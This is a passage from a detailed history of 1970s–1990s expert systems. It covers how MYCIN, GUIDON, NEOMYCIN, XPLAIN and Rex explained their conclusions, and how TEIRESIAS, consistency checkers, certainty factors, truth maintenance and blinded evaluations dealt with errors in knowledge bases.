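HOW moves down the tree. When the user asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, MYCIN displays Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). When the user then asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the question number, 11. The explanation has then reached a fact that the physician typed in and can check against the laboratory's report.

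After a consultation, users could type questions in English. MYCIN interpreted them with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 sentence patterns, which were enough for such a narrow subject. A user could ask, for example, why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. The history tree alone could not answer this because the relevant rule had never run. A special routine searched the knowledge base for rules that could have concluded "streptococcus" and found Rule 033, which requires the bacterium to be round. MYCIN had already recorded with certainty that this bacterium was a rod.

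### Faithful to the rules

These explanations were faithful almost automatically, because the inference engine ran a stored rule and the explanation facility translated the same rule into English. Nobody had to write a separate account and keep it up to date. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, contrasts this method with "canned text", which programmers write in advance and attach to parts of a program. If someone later changes the program but not the text, the text describes a procedure that the program no longer follows.

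The guarantee covered the rules but not everything MYCIN printed. The explanation facility could read the rules but not the inference engine's code, so programmers had built their understanding of the engine into the routines that answered each type of question. If they had changed how the engine selected rules without revising those routines, MYCIN could have given a false reason for not using a rule.

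More importantly, as in the Houston example, a faithful explanation can rest on a false entry. If the experts had been wrong about hospital infections, MYCIN would have printed the mistaken Rule 037 in the same words, with the same certainty factor of 0.8. A specialist in infectious disease might have objected, but a physician who consulted MYCIN because they lacked that knowledge probably would not have.

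The user also could not ask MYCIN to justify a rule. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the program could interpret WHY only as a request for the rule that used a piece of information and the goal that the rule served. A physician who typed WHY again to learn why hospital infections should differ from others got only the next rule in the tree.

### What GUIDON could not teach

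This limitation became obvious when William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to train medical students. His tutoring program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. It discussed MYCIN's cases with a student and used about 200 rules of its own to decide when to ask a question, give new information or present a conclusion. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the 1984 book, reports that the team was wrong to assume that a knowledge base good enough for expert advice would also be good enough for teaching.

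*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes the session that changed Clancey's view of the rules. A student suggested that a patient's infection might come from *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis, and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this. But the knowledge base contained a rule that linked *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55, so the student's answer was reasonable and GUIDON's reply was false.

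The rule had other conditions that MYCIN had not yet established, so it had concluded nothing about *Neisseria*. GUIDON then treated the missing conclusion as if it meant the age was irrelevant. This mistake resembles reporting that an untested rock contains no rubidium, except that GUIDON lacked an inference rather than a measurement.

GUIDON could not avoid the mistake using the rule alone, because the rule did not mark age as the medically important condition. Another rule linked the bacterium *Diplococcus* to alcoholic patients over 17. The age condition in that rule only kept MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, and being 34 is no reason to suspect *Diplococcus*. The age conditions in the two rules looked alike, and only the physicians and programmers who wrote them knew that they served different purposes.

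The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to explain. When several rules could help with a goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It asked about alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543) for that reason alone, though a student might reasonably have looked for a medical one. But some orderings did have a medical basis. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis, then that the meningitis was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria. That is a sensible way to narrow down a diagnosis, but the people who wrote the rules had built it into the order of the rules' conditions without recording why. A student watching MYCIN could not tell which parts of the sequence to imitate.

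### The tetracycline rule

Clancey went through MYCIN's rules to find out what else their authors had left out. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight (in his 1986 account, under seven). Behind it is a short chain of causes and values:

1. The child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to the growing teeth and bones.
3. The teeth become permanently discolored.
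4. People don't want discolored teeth, so the physician should not prescribe the drug.

MYCIN's rule prohibited tetracycline based on the child's age, without representing the reasoning in between. That is enough in ordinary cases, because the reasoning is always the same. But suppose a child has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the only drug available. A physician who knows that the rule exists to prevent discolored teeth can break it to save the child's life. MYCIN had no representation of this harm, so it could not weigh it against anything else.

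Clancey sorted the knowledge around such a rule by the different answers a physician might give to "Why?"

| Kind of knowledge | A possible answer | What MYCIN contained |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The patient is four, so I won't prescribe tetracycline | The rule itself |
| Support | The drug discolors growing teeth | Nothing that the program could use |
| Structure | Age is one of several patient factors that can rule out a drug | No explicit classification |
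| Strategy | I check for reasons against a drug when I choose the treatment | A procedure hidden in the order of rules and conditions |

Clancey found that the experts mostly hadn't reasoned through the missing steps themselves, so the knowledge engineers hadn't cut them out. Physicians often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or came up with a justification so slowly and tentatively that they had clearly not been using it. A perfect record of an expert's conscious reasoning would therefore still have lacked much of the support for the rules. A user given an explanation that mentioned the teeth would have learned why the rule was a good one, but not how the expert had reached the decision.

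Support also has no natural end, because somebody can ask how the drug binds to bone, then why those molecules bind, and soon the answers are about chemistry. Clancey suggested that an explanation satisfies people when it connects with something they already understand. For example, most people accept an unpleasant effect on the body as a reason not to use a drug, and few ask about the chemistry.

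This describes well when people stop asking, but an explanation that satisfies them can still be false. In Clancey's example, medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid indicates bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Research has discredited this explanation, but it is still a useful way to remember a correct rule.

Clancey's next system, NEOMYCIN, dealt with strategy and structure. Clancey and Reed Letsinger recorded a physician, Tim Beckett, known at Stanford as a good teacher. Much of his advice contained no medical terms. For example, he advised students to ask general questions before specific ones and to consider serious causes as well as common ones. NEOMYCIN held this kind of advice in "meta-rules", including one that made the program pursue any unusual causes of its current hypothesis. A separate store of medical facts listed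 those causes. NEOMYCIN could then answer WHY by naming the diagnostic task it was carrying out, such as testing a hypothesis, and a student could apply the same procedure to an unfamiliar disease.

The conversion took many hours of work with the original authors, who had to reconstruct what each condition in their rules was for. NEOMYCIN also left out most of the support. Clancey called support explanations a "bottomless pit" and thought that strategy and structure were limited enough to study thoroughly. This was a sensible research decision, but it meant that NEOMYCIN was better at explaining why it asked a question than why its medical facts were true.

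### Keeping the reasons for a program

William Swartout worked on how programs could support their recommendations. He started with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to use the program and say aloud any questions they had. One asked why it had recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

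The Advisor could already translate its own code into English. When a user asked how it checked a patient's calcium, it replied that if the level was above 10, or if the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, it set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list of reasons. This explanation was faithful to the code, but the last step was only bookkeeping, and the medical reason for the check was missing. Digitalis can make other parts of the heart take over from its natural pacemaker, and high calcium makes this more likely, so the combination can cause a dangerous irregular heartbeat.

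Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares a program to a cake recipe. A cook can follow the recipe without knowing what the baking powder does, and a program can run correctly without containing the reasons for its steps. The programmer used those reasons to write the code but left them out of it. Swartout's solution was to have another program write the Advisor and record why it wrote each part.

The part of XPLAIN that wrote programs drew on a domain model, which held facts such as the effects of digitalis and calcium on the heart, and on domain principles, which held general methods. One principle was roughly that if a drug and some condition both contribute to the same dangerous effect, the program should check for the condition and reduce the dose if it is present. To produce the calcium check, XPLAIN started from the goal of anticipating toxic effects, found this principle, and searched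 the domain model for facts that fitted it. It then wrote the code and recorded which facts and principle it had used. When a user later asked why the dose had been reduced, XPLAIN looked up the step in this record and put the medical reason into English.

A justification from XPLAIN could not easily diverge from the program, because XPLAIN generated the code from the same facts that it cited in the justification. This tied the justification to the code more closely than a programmer's comment could. But if someone had entered a false statement about calcium in the domain model, XPLAIN would have written a faulty program and a justification that matched it.

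The method also took a lot of work. Somebody had to write down the medical knowledge fully enough for a machine to construct a program from it, whereas a human programmer could have kept much of it in memory. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the Advisor this way but set aside several difficult problems of automatic programming, including how to recover from a dead end. Some of the work could be reused, because most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would also apply to other drugs. But XPLAIN offered little help with a system like MYCIN, whose rules already existed with no record of the reasons behind them.

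### Explaining by another route

XPLAIN still tied the explanation closely to the program, though Clancey had already loosened that connection in an experiment. He wrote a program that related the conditions in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism and *Diplococcus*, its explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

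MYCIN had not gone through any of these steps. Clancey didn't think it should have, because a physician usually can't observe how an organism traveled through the body and often infers the route from the diagnosis. A causal story is useful for checking that a diagnosis makes sense and for teaching it to others, but it can be a slow and unreliable way to find one.

Michael Wick and William Thompson turned this separation into a general design in *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992). They thought that a trace of a program's steps suited the engineers who maintained it better than the people who used it. Human experts rarely explain a conclusion by replaying every step, including the false starts. They build a clear argument from the evidence to the conclusion, and may include facts they did not use to solve the problem. Wick and Thompson therefore treated explaining a conclusion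 as a separate problem from reaching it. Their program, Rex, received the expert system's conclusion and some of its reasoning, then used separate knowledge of the subject to construct an argument for that conclusion.

The expert system can use whatever shortcuts work best, and the explanation can follow an order that a person understands. The designers can also improve the explanations without changing the rules that produce the advice.

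Wick and Thompson gave up MYCIN's guarantee of faithfulness. Suppose an expert system recommends a drug because of a faulty rule about the patient's age, and the explanation program finds a good argument for the same drug in the laboratory results. The explanation may be entirely true and the advice may be right, but the user never sees the faulty rule, which may produce bad advice for the next patient. Wick and Thompson let designers control how much of the original reasoning the explanation had to take into account. The less it had to take into account, the less it revealed about what the expert system had done.

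Whether this is a defect depends on what the user wants to know. A physician deciding whether to give a particular patient a drug mainly needs good evidence for the drug, which a reconstructed argument can supply. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the system for a year needs to know how it reaches its conclusions, and a trace shows that better, even if it is tedious to read. People reading a language model's chain of thought have the same two needs. Wick and Thompson at least separated the explanation from the reasoning deliberately, and their users could know about the separation.

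### What physicians asked for

The MYCIN team believed from early on that physicians would not accept advice without reasons. They never tried the program on hospital wards, so they could not observe whether busy physicians would use WHY and HOW. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked physicians what they wanted instead. Their sample consisted of 85 physicians who had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980, and 61 others from Stanford and the surrounding community. The second group came from a mailing to 149 people, of whom 41% replied. (*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives the total as 200 physicians, but the survey itself reports 146.)

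The physicians judged 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do. On the scale that Teach and Shortliffe used, −2 meant that a capability was unimportant and +2 that it was important. These are seven of the average ratings:

| The program should ... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
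| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

Explanation ranked first among the 15 statements. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were very accurate.

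The survey can't show whether physicians valued explanation more than ordinary accuracy. Its two statements about errors demanded perfection, which physicians don't expect from their colleagues either, and no statement asked for a program as accurate as a specialist. The physicians were also predicting what they would want from a kind of program that few of them can have used, and 46% had no experience with computers. The course raised their average demand from 0.44 to 0.72 but did not change the order of importance, so the preference for explanation was at least fairly stable. The ratings don't show how that preference would have affected their behavior.

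### What persuaded auditors

Fourteen years after Teach and Shortliffe published their survey, there was still little evidence that explanations influenced users' confidence in expert systems. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested whether they did by having 20 practicing auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system in a laboratory. They compared three types of explanation. A trace, like MYCIN's, reports the steps that led to a conclusion. A justification, which Swartout aimed to provide, gives the reasons behind a step. A strategy explanation, which NEOMYCIN could give, describes the overall plan.

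Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications changed their attitudes most. The study tested only twenty people in a laboratory, and a simulated system can present tidier explanations than a real one. Still, the result fits what Clancey and Swartout had found. A trace shows which rule the system used, but people who ask "why?" often want a reason to believe the rule.

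The auditors were persuaded most by justifications, which is a concern for truthfulness because justifications are the hardest kind of explanation to tie to the program's actual reasoning. A trace is the easiest kind to keep faithful, because a program can record it as it runs. A justification needs additional knowledge, and unless the builders connect it to the program as carefully as Swartout did, it may have little to do with how the program reached its answer.

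Acceptance is also an ambiguous measure of success, because a persuasive explanation can lead people to accept bad advice as well as good. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in fields like auditing, where decisions have serious consequences and people cannot easily check whether they were correct.

To learn whether explanations made users more discerning or only more trusting, an experimenter would have to give people a mixture of right and wrong advice, explain only some of it, and count how often they accepted each kind. A useful explanation would make people more likely to reject the wrong advice without making them reject much more of the right advice. Experiments of this kind seem to have been rare before 1996, so the early literature gives little basis for deciding which effect explanations had.

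The builders of these systems hoped explanations would both reveal a program's limits and persuade its users. Swartout wrote that an explanation could help a user discover that a program was operating beyond its expertise. The MYCIN team listed persuasion among the purposes of explanation, alongside understanding, education, acceptance and debugging. The evidence for debugging was the most direct, since experts and knowledge engineers used explanations to find mistakes. They could trace a bad conclusion to the rule that produced it and, unlike the physicians and auditors, could then change the rule.

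## Finding and repairing errors in a knowledge base, 1976 to 1994

An explanation leads an expert to a faulty rule only after someone has noticed a faulty conclusion. A knowledge base with hundreds of rules may contain mistakes that no case has exposed, and a fact that was correct when entered may later become false. So the builders of expert systems needed ways to look for errors before they did harm, and to repair the knowledge base after a stored fact turned out to be false.

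### How an error gets into a rule

*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes the stages by which knowledge enters a program. An expert first learns a subject through study and experience, and may learn some of it wrongly or incompletely. The expert and a knowledge engineer then express this knowledge in the program's notation. If the expert doesn't understand computers and the engineer doesn't understand medicine, they can misunderstand each other and not notice until the program gives bad advice. Finally, someone types in the rule and may make a spelling or syntax error.

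*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the MYCIN team's 1984 book, reports that one of the program's questions was whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate". Suppose a specialist and an engineer are writing a rule that depends on the answer. The specialist might have an outdated idea of how much of the drug the infection requires. The engineer might take "adequate" to mean the usual dose when the specialist meant enough for this infection, or might type a certainty factor of 0.08 instead of 0.8. The physician who uses the program may understand "adequate" in yet another way. Software can catch a misspelled word, but all of these mistakes leave the rule correctly formed.

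### Tracing a wrong conclusion with TEIRESIAS

Randall Davis, who wrote MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands, also built TEIRESIAS, a program that helped an expert correct MYCIN's rules without a programmer. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, published a complete session. MYCIN has just named two likely causes of a patient's blood infection, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert objects that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that two other bacteria should be. TEIRESIAS starts with the wrong entry:

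1. It prints the rule that produced *Pseudomonas*, Rule 184. If the organism's category is unknown, and the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, there is weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas*.
2. The expert replies that the rule is correct but that its first condition should have failed, because MYCIN should have put the organism in the family Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS prints the two rules that could have reached that conclusion and marks the condition that stopped each one. The expert approves both rules and agrees that neither should have applied to this patient.
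4. All the rules are correct but the conclusion is wrong, so a rule must be missing. TEIRESIAS asks for one that would identify the category in this case.

The missing rule left a category unknown, and MYCIN's Rule 184 treated an unknown category as a reason to suspect *Pseudomonas*, so the gap became evidence for a false answer. The closed-world assumption can cause the same problem in a database because it treats any missing statement as false.

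Davis thought a specific case made the expert's job much easier. Few specialists can list all the knowledge about infections that a program needs, but many can say what they know about the patient at hand that the program evidently lacks. The expert in the session typed a rule with two conditions: the patient has a primary infection of the blood, and the culture came from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS, which interpreted English word by word, turned these into four. One of them, which came from the word "infection", required the patient to have caught the infection in the hospital. This patient had not, so the rule would have failed in the case it was meant to fix. The expert saw the mistake when TEIRESIAS translated the rule back into English, and corrected it.

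TEIRESIAS then compared the new rule with a statistical summary of the existing ones. Most rules that used the site and type of infection to find a category also included a condition about how the organism had entered the body. TEIRESIAS suggested adding the condition that the organism came from the digestive tract, as in this patient, and the expert accepted. When TEIRESIAS reran the case, the results no longer included *Pseudomonas* and now included both missing bacteria, because another rule could now use the category.

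Davis had created the error by deleting a rule from MYCIN, so a good repair was certain to exist. The session shows how the method works, but not how often it would succeed with a real error. The suggested condition also made the rule narrower than the expert's version, based on one patient and the habits of earlier rule writers. If those writers had all overlooked something, TEIRESIAS would have had no basis for suggesting it. Rerunning a single case could not show how the new rule would affect MYCIN's conclusions about other patients. A later tool in EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN without its medical knowledge, compared new results with stored correct answers from earlier consultations.

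Even with TEIRESIAS, the team still needed knowledge engineers. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that the team's attempts to rely on them less mostly failed. Experts in complicated fields had little time for the work, and the team had no tools for reconciling experts who thought in different concepts. Its best solution was to make one person, a "czar", responsible for keeping the knowledge base coherent.

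### Checking every combination

ONCOCIN advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients receiving experimental treatments. Each treatment followed a protocol that specified the drugs, the laboratory tests and the circumstances in which to change a dose. ONCOCIN's rules drew definite conclusions, without certainty factors, and only a few conditions mattered for any one dose. Suwa and colleagues could therefore write a program that listed every combination of conditions and checked which rules applied to each. It looked for four kinds of problem:

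- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other applies whenever it does.
- A missing rule: no rule covers a situation that needs a decision.

The published example concerns the dose of cytoxan, a cancer drug, in a combination of drugs called CVP. Somebody had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the changes had introduced errors. The rules used three conditions, each with two relevant values, which makes eight combinations. In simplified form, the table that Suwa and colleagues printed looks like this, with doses in milligrams per square meter of body surface:

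| | Blood counts call for a lower dose? | First cycle of treatment? | First cycle after significant radiation? | Rule and dose | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | No | Yes | Yes | Rule 80: 250 | |
| C2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rules 667 and 67: 250, reduced for the blood counts | Redundancy |
| C3 | No | Yes | No | Rule 76: previous dose plus 50 | |
| C4 | Yes | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
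| C5 | No | No | Yes | Rule 82: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is smaller | |
| C6 | Yes | No | Yes | Rule 600: as in C5. Rule 69: as in C5, reduced for the blood counts | Conflict |
| C7 | No | No | No | Rule 76: previous dose plus 50 | |
| C8 | Yes | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rule 76 also fits C1 and C5, but the checker did not report a conflict because Rule 76 is a default rule, which ONCOCIN used only if the ordinary rules had failed.

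The conflict in C6 could have affected a patient. Once a rule had supplied a value, ONCOCIN tried no others, so if it reached Rule 600 before Rule 69, it would recommend the full dose for someone whose blood counts required a lower one. In C4 and C8, no rule covered a patient with low blood counts and no recent radiation. The checker could print the missing rule in English with a blank for the dose, but only an oncologist could supply the dose.

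The team ran the checker periodically while building ONCOCIN, and it suggested rules that the oncologist had overlooked. The conflicts and redundancies it found usually arose because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or treatment, which put the rule in the wrong table. Even a false alarm could be useful. The checker once reported a missing rule for a meaningless combination, and the discussion that followed showed that several yes-or-no questions were better treated as one question with several answers.

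This method finds an omission before any patient is affected, which TEIRESIAS could not do. But each extra condition with two values doubles the number of rows, so ten such conditions need 1,024 rows. Many of these will be impossible, such as those for pregnant men, and the program needs more medical knowledge to identify them. More importantly, the checker compares rules only with one another. If Rule 80 had given the dose as 2,500 milligrams instead of 250, C1 would still have had exactly one rule, and the checker would have reported no problem.

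### Certainty factors and duplicated evidence

Redundant rules did little harm in ONCOCIN, which stopped at the first success. The main danger was that someone would later change one copy and forget the other. In MYCIN, redundant rules could change the answer, because it applied all the relevant rules and combined their certainty factors. If one rule supports a conclusion with factor a, and another supports it with factor b, the combined factor is

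a + b(1 − a)

A rule's factor works like the share of the remaining doubt that the rule removes. A rule with a factor of 0.5 removes half the doubt, and a second removes half of what is left, for a total of 0.75. This is reasonable if the two rules rely on independent findings. But if someone enters the same rule twice under different numbers, the support for the conclusion also rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and a third copy raises it to 0.875, even though the patient's condition has not changed.

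With n rules of equal strength c, the total is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ, so even weak rules soon add up to near certainty. Ten rules of strength 0.3 give 0.97. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* calls this a limitation in some fields but says it never became a serious problem for MYCIN.

Duplicated evidence is hard to spot when the duplicates look different. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands had died in the Chernobyl disaster. Three independent reports would be strong evidence, but if all three came from a single telephone interview, they would be worth little more than one. A program using certainty factors treats both cases the same way. Its rules are correct, but it combines them as if they were independent.

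Another of Heckerman's examples shows that the rules can push a belief in the wrong direction. A man's neighbors call to tell him that his burglar alarm is ringing, and one rule treats an alarm as strong evidence of a burglary. The radio then reports an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. Another rule treats the earthquake as evidence for the alarm, so the program becomes more confident about the alarm and therefore about the burglary. A sensible person would become less confident about the burglary, because the earthquake explains the alarm.

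Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't solve the problem, because news of an earthquake should affect the man's belief about burglars only if someone has telephoned. The rule writer would need a separate rule for every combination of calls and news, which defeats the purpose of having small, independent rules. Heckerman preferred belief networks, which explicitly represent the dependencies between statements and use probability theory to combine the evidence.

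The MYCIN team knew that evidence in different rules could overlap, and partly wanted it to. A high fever and a high white cell count both indicate a severe infection, and a program with a rule for each can still work if one result is missing. When both were available, though, MYCIN could count their common information twice. The team dealt with this by hand, putting related findings into a single rule where possible and otherwise choosing certainty factors that allowed for the overlap. An editing program could help find rules that used the same term, but only a physician could recognize findings with a common medical cause.

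### A justification that failed

The team had originally tried to derive certainty factors from probability theory. For evidence e that favors a hypothesis h, it defined the factor as

CF = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

where P(h) is the probability of h before the evidence and P(h|e) the probability afterward. The numerator is the increase in belief, and the denominator is the most that belief could have increased.

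*Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) showed that certainty factors can put hypotheses in the wrong order. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first rose by 0.1 out of a possible 0.2, so its certainty factor is 0.5. The second rose by 0.6 out of a possible 0.8, so its certainty factor is 0.75. MYCIN ranked hypotheses by certainty factor, so it would have put the second one higher, even though the first is still more probable.

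Adams also found that much of the model amounted to ordinary probability theory with strong assumptions of independence. Under those assumptions, the factor an expert gives one rule limits the factors that other rules can have. For a disease that affects one person in eleven, if one finding has a factor of 0.7, a second independent finding can have a factor of at most about 0.04, because a higher one would push the probability of the disease above 1. An expert who judged each finding separately could not have noticed this limit. An earlier paper by Heckerman, *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, reported that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them.

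In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team agreed that its attempt at a theoretical justification of certainty factors "was flawed". The numbers combined how likely a conclusion was with how dangerous it would be to ignore. For instance, a rule about burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it often causes fatal infections and resists common antibiotics. The team concluded that certainty factors were better understood as measures of how important it was to act on a conclusion. This makes sense for choosing a treatment, but it means nobody could measure MYCIN's calibration by counting how often conclusions with a factor of 0.8 were true.

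The theoretical faults seem to have done little harm to MYCIN's treatment recommendations. In 1979, William Clancey and Greg Cooper took ten meningitis cases and rounded all the certainty factors in the rules to increasingly coarse scales. When the only positive values left were 0.333, 0.666 and 1, MYCIN listed different organisms in five of the ten cases but changed the treatment in only one. With only 0.5 and 1, it listed different organisms in nine cases and changed the treatment in three. One drug often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could be wrong about the organism and still recommend the right drug. Its chains of reasoning were also short, so errors had less chance to build up. Such errors would have mattered much more in a program that had to name a single correct organism.

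One fault in MYCIN's arithmetic occasionally led to wrong inferences. Early versions added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine favorable rules might bring the support to 0.999, and a single unfavorable rule with a factor of 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, just below the threshold of 0.2, so MYCIN disregarded the conclusion. The team changed the formula in about 1977. Checking the medical rules would not have found this error, because it was in the inference engine.

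### Withdrawing what depended on a false fact

After someone corrects an entry, the program may still hold conclusions it drew from the old version. Truth maintenance systems solve this by recording the reasons for every conclusion. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, traces them to Jon Doyle's master's thesis at MIT in the late 1970s. Usually, a separate component draws the inferences and the truth maintenance system keeps the records.

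The Dallas example needs three steps:

1. Somebody enters the fact that Dallas County is in Texas.
2. The program combines this with the fact that Dallas is the seat of Dallas County, applies Rule 1, and concludes that Texas contains Dallas. The truth maintenance system records the two facts and the rule as the reasons.
3. The program combines that conclusion with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, and concludes that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. The system records these reasons too.

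Suppose somebody withdraws the first fact. The conclusion in step 2 loses one of its reasons, so the system withdraws it, then does the same with the conclusion in step 3. It keeps the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, which didn't depend on where Dallas County was. If an atlas entry had independently supported the conclusion that Texas contains Dallas, the system would have kept that conclusion and the answer "Austin". Without records of these reasons, a program has to start its reasoning again or risk keeping an answer that nothing supports.

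The reasons for a belief must eventually lead back to something that doesn't depend on that belief. If A is the only reason for B, and B is the only reason for A, the system should withdraw both. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) described algorithms that enforced this rule and updated only the beliefs that a change affected.

The records also help with contradictions. Suppose a program concludes that Dallas is in both Texas and Oklahoma. Belnap's logic would keep the contradiction from spreading, but leave it in place. Doyle's system could trace the two conclusions back to the assumptions behind them, and the program could then give up one assumption and leave everything else alone. He called this dependency-directed backtracking. It narrows the search to a few assumptions, but a person or a further test still has to determine which one is wrong.

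De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-Based TMS*, developed a truth maintenance system that kept track of several sets of assumptions at once. It labeled each conclusion with the sets sufficient to support it. The label for "Texas contains Dallas" might list two sets, one assuming that the county record is right and the other assuming that the atlas is. A program could then compare what followed from different assumptions without repeatedly withdrawing and restoring them. But the labels could grow very large, because twenty assumptions can form over a million sets. DeCoste (1991) designed a variant to avoid what he called "label explosions".

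Truth maintenance systems keep conclusions consistent with their recorded reasons, but they can't detect that a stored fact is false, such as one that puts Dallas County in the wrong state. Doyle later used the more accurate name "reason maintenance". The systems did let people correct one fact and find everything the program had derived from it, whereas knowledge editing in a language model has no such record to follow.

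The records also covered only the program's own inferences. MYCIN's tetracycline rule depended on a fact about children's teeth, but the program did not contain that fact. If research had disproved it, no truth maintenance system could have identified the rule as needing revision.

### The upkeep of XCON

Much of the work on a commercial system was revising its rules. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to check customers' orders and work out how the parts of each computer should fit together. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had grown over seven years to 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day.

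XCON was a success by the standards of its time, and most of these changes were needed because Digital kept introducing new products, not because the rules had been badly written. A correct rule about which parts fitted together could be out of date within months. Any change could also introduce a new error. The rules still worked satisfactorily, but they had become increasingly difficult to change, and Digital was rebuilding XCON with a method called RIME, which gave the rules a more explicit structure.

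MYCIN's infectious disease knowledge base never had to be kept up to date over a long period, because its team stopped developing it in 1978. A research program can be up to date for the length of an experiment, but to remain truthful for years, a program like XCON needed a permanent staff who understood both the products and thousands of existing rules. Counting how many questions a system answers correctly does not measure that expense.

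### Testing MYCIN against physicians

A knowledge base can pass every logical check and still give bad advice, as the imaginary 2,500-milligram dose shows. The MYCIN team found that checking the rules against one another was not enough in a field that relied on informal judgment, and decided that the best test was to try the program on cases. Cases can reveal that the rules are wrong about patients, which comparing the rules cannot. But Suwa and colleagues warned that even hundreds of test cases can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors.

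The first evaluations of MYCIN were hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed with one another about the best treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore hid the source of each prescription from the judges. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford, from specialists to a medical student, prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. With the treatment the patient had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case.

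Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all one hundred prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They called a prescription acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
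|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest rating, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. With just ten cases, it is reasonable to conclude that it performed about as well as the Stanford specialists on this task. MYCIN also prescribed drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the physicians who had treated the patients never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

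The judges did not agree on the right answers, so the 65% is not an accuracy rate. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the judges chose penicillin alone. The other four judges wanted a second drug and rejected MYCIN's prescription. No prescriber could have satisfied everyone on that case. The last column of the table is a more objective measure, since laboratories eventually identified the organisms, but it doesn't penalize a physician for prescribing too many drugs.

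Yu and colleagues chose difficult and varied cases, so the results can't show how MYCIN would have done with a typical series of patients. All the prescribers worked from summaries that someone else had prepared. The study therefore tested MYCIN's medical judgment, but not whether a busy physician would give it the right information or follow its advice.

### Broader programs and verified diagnoses

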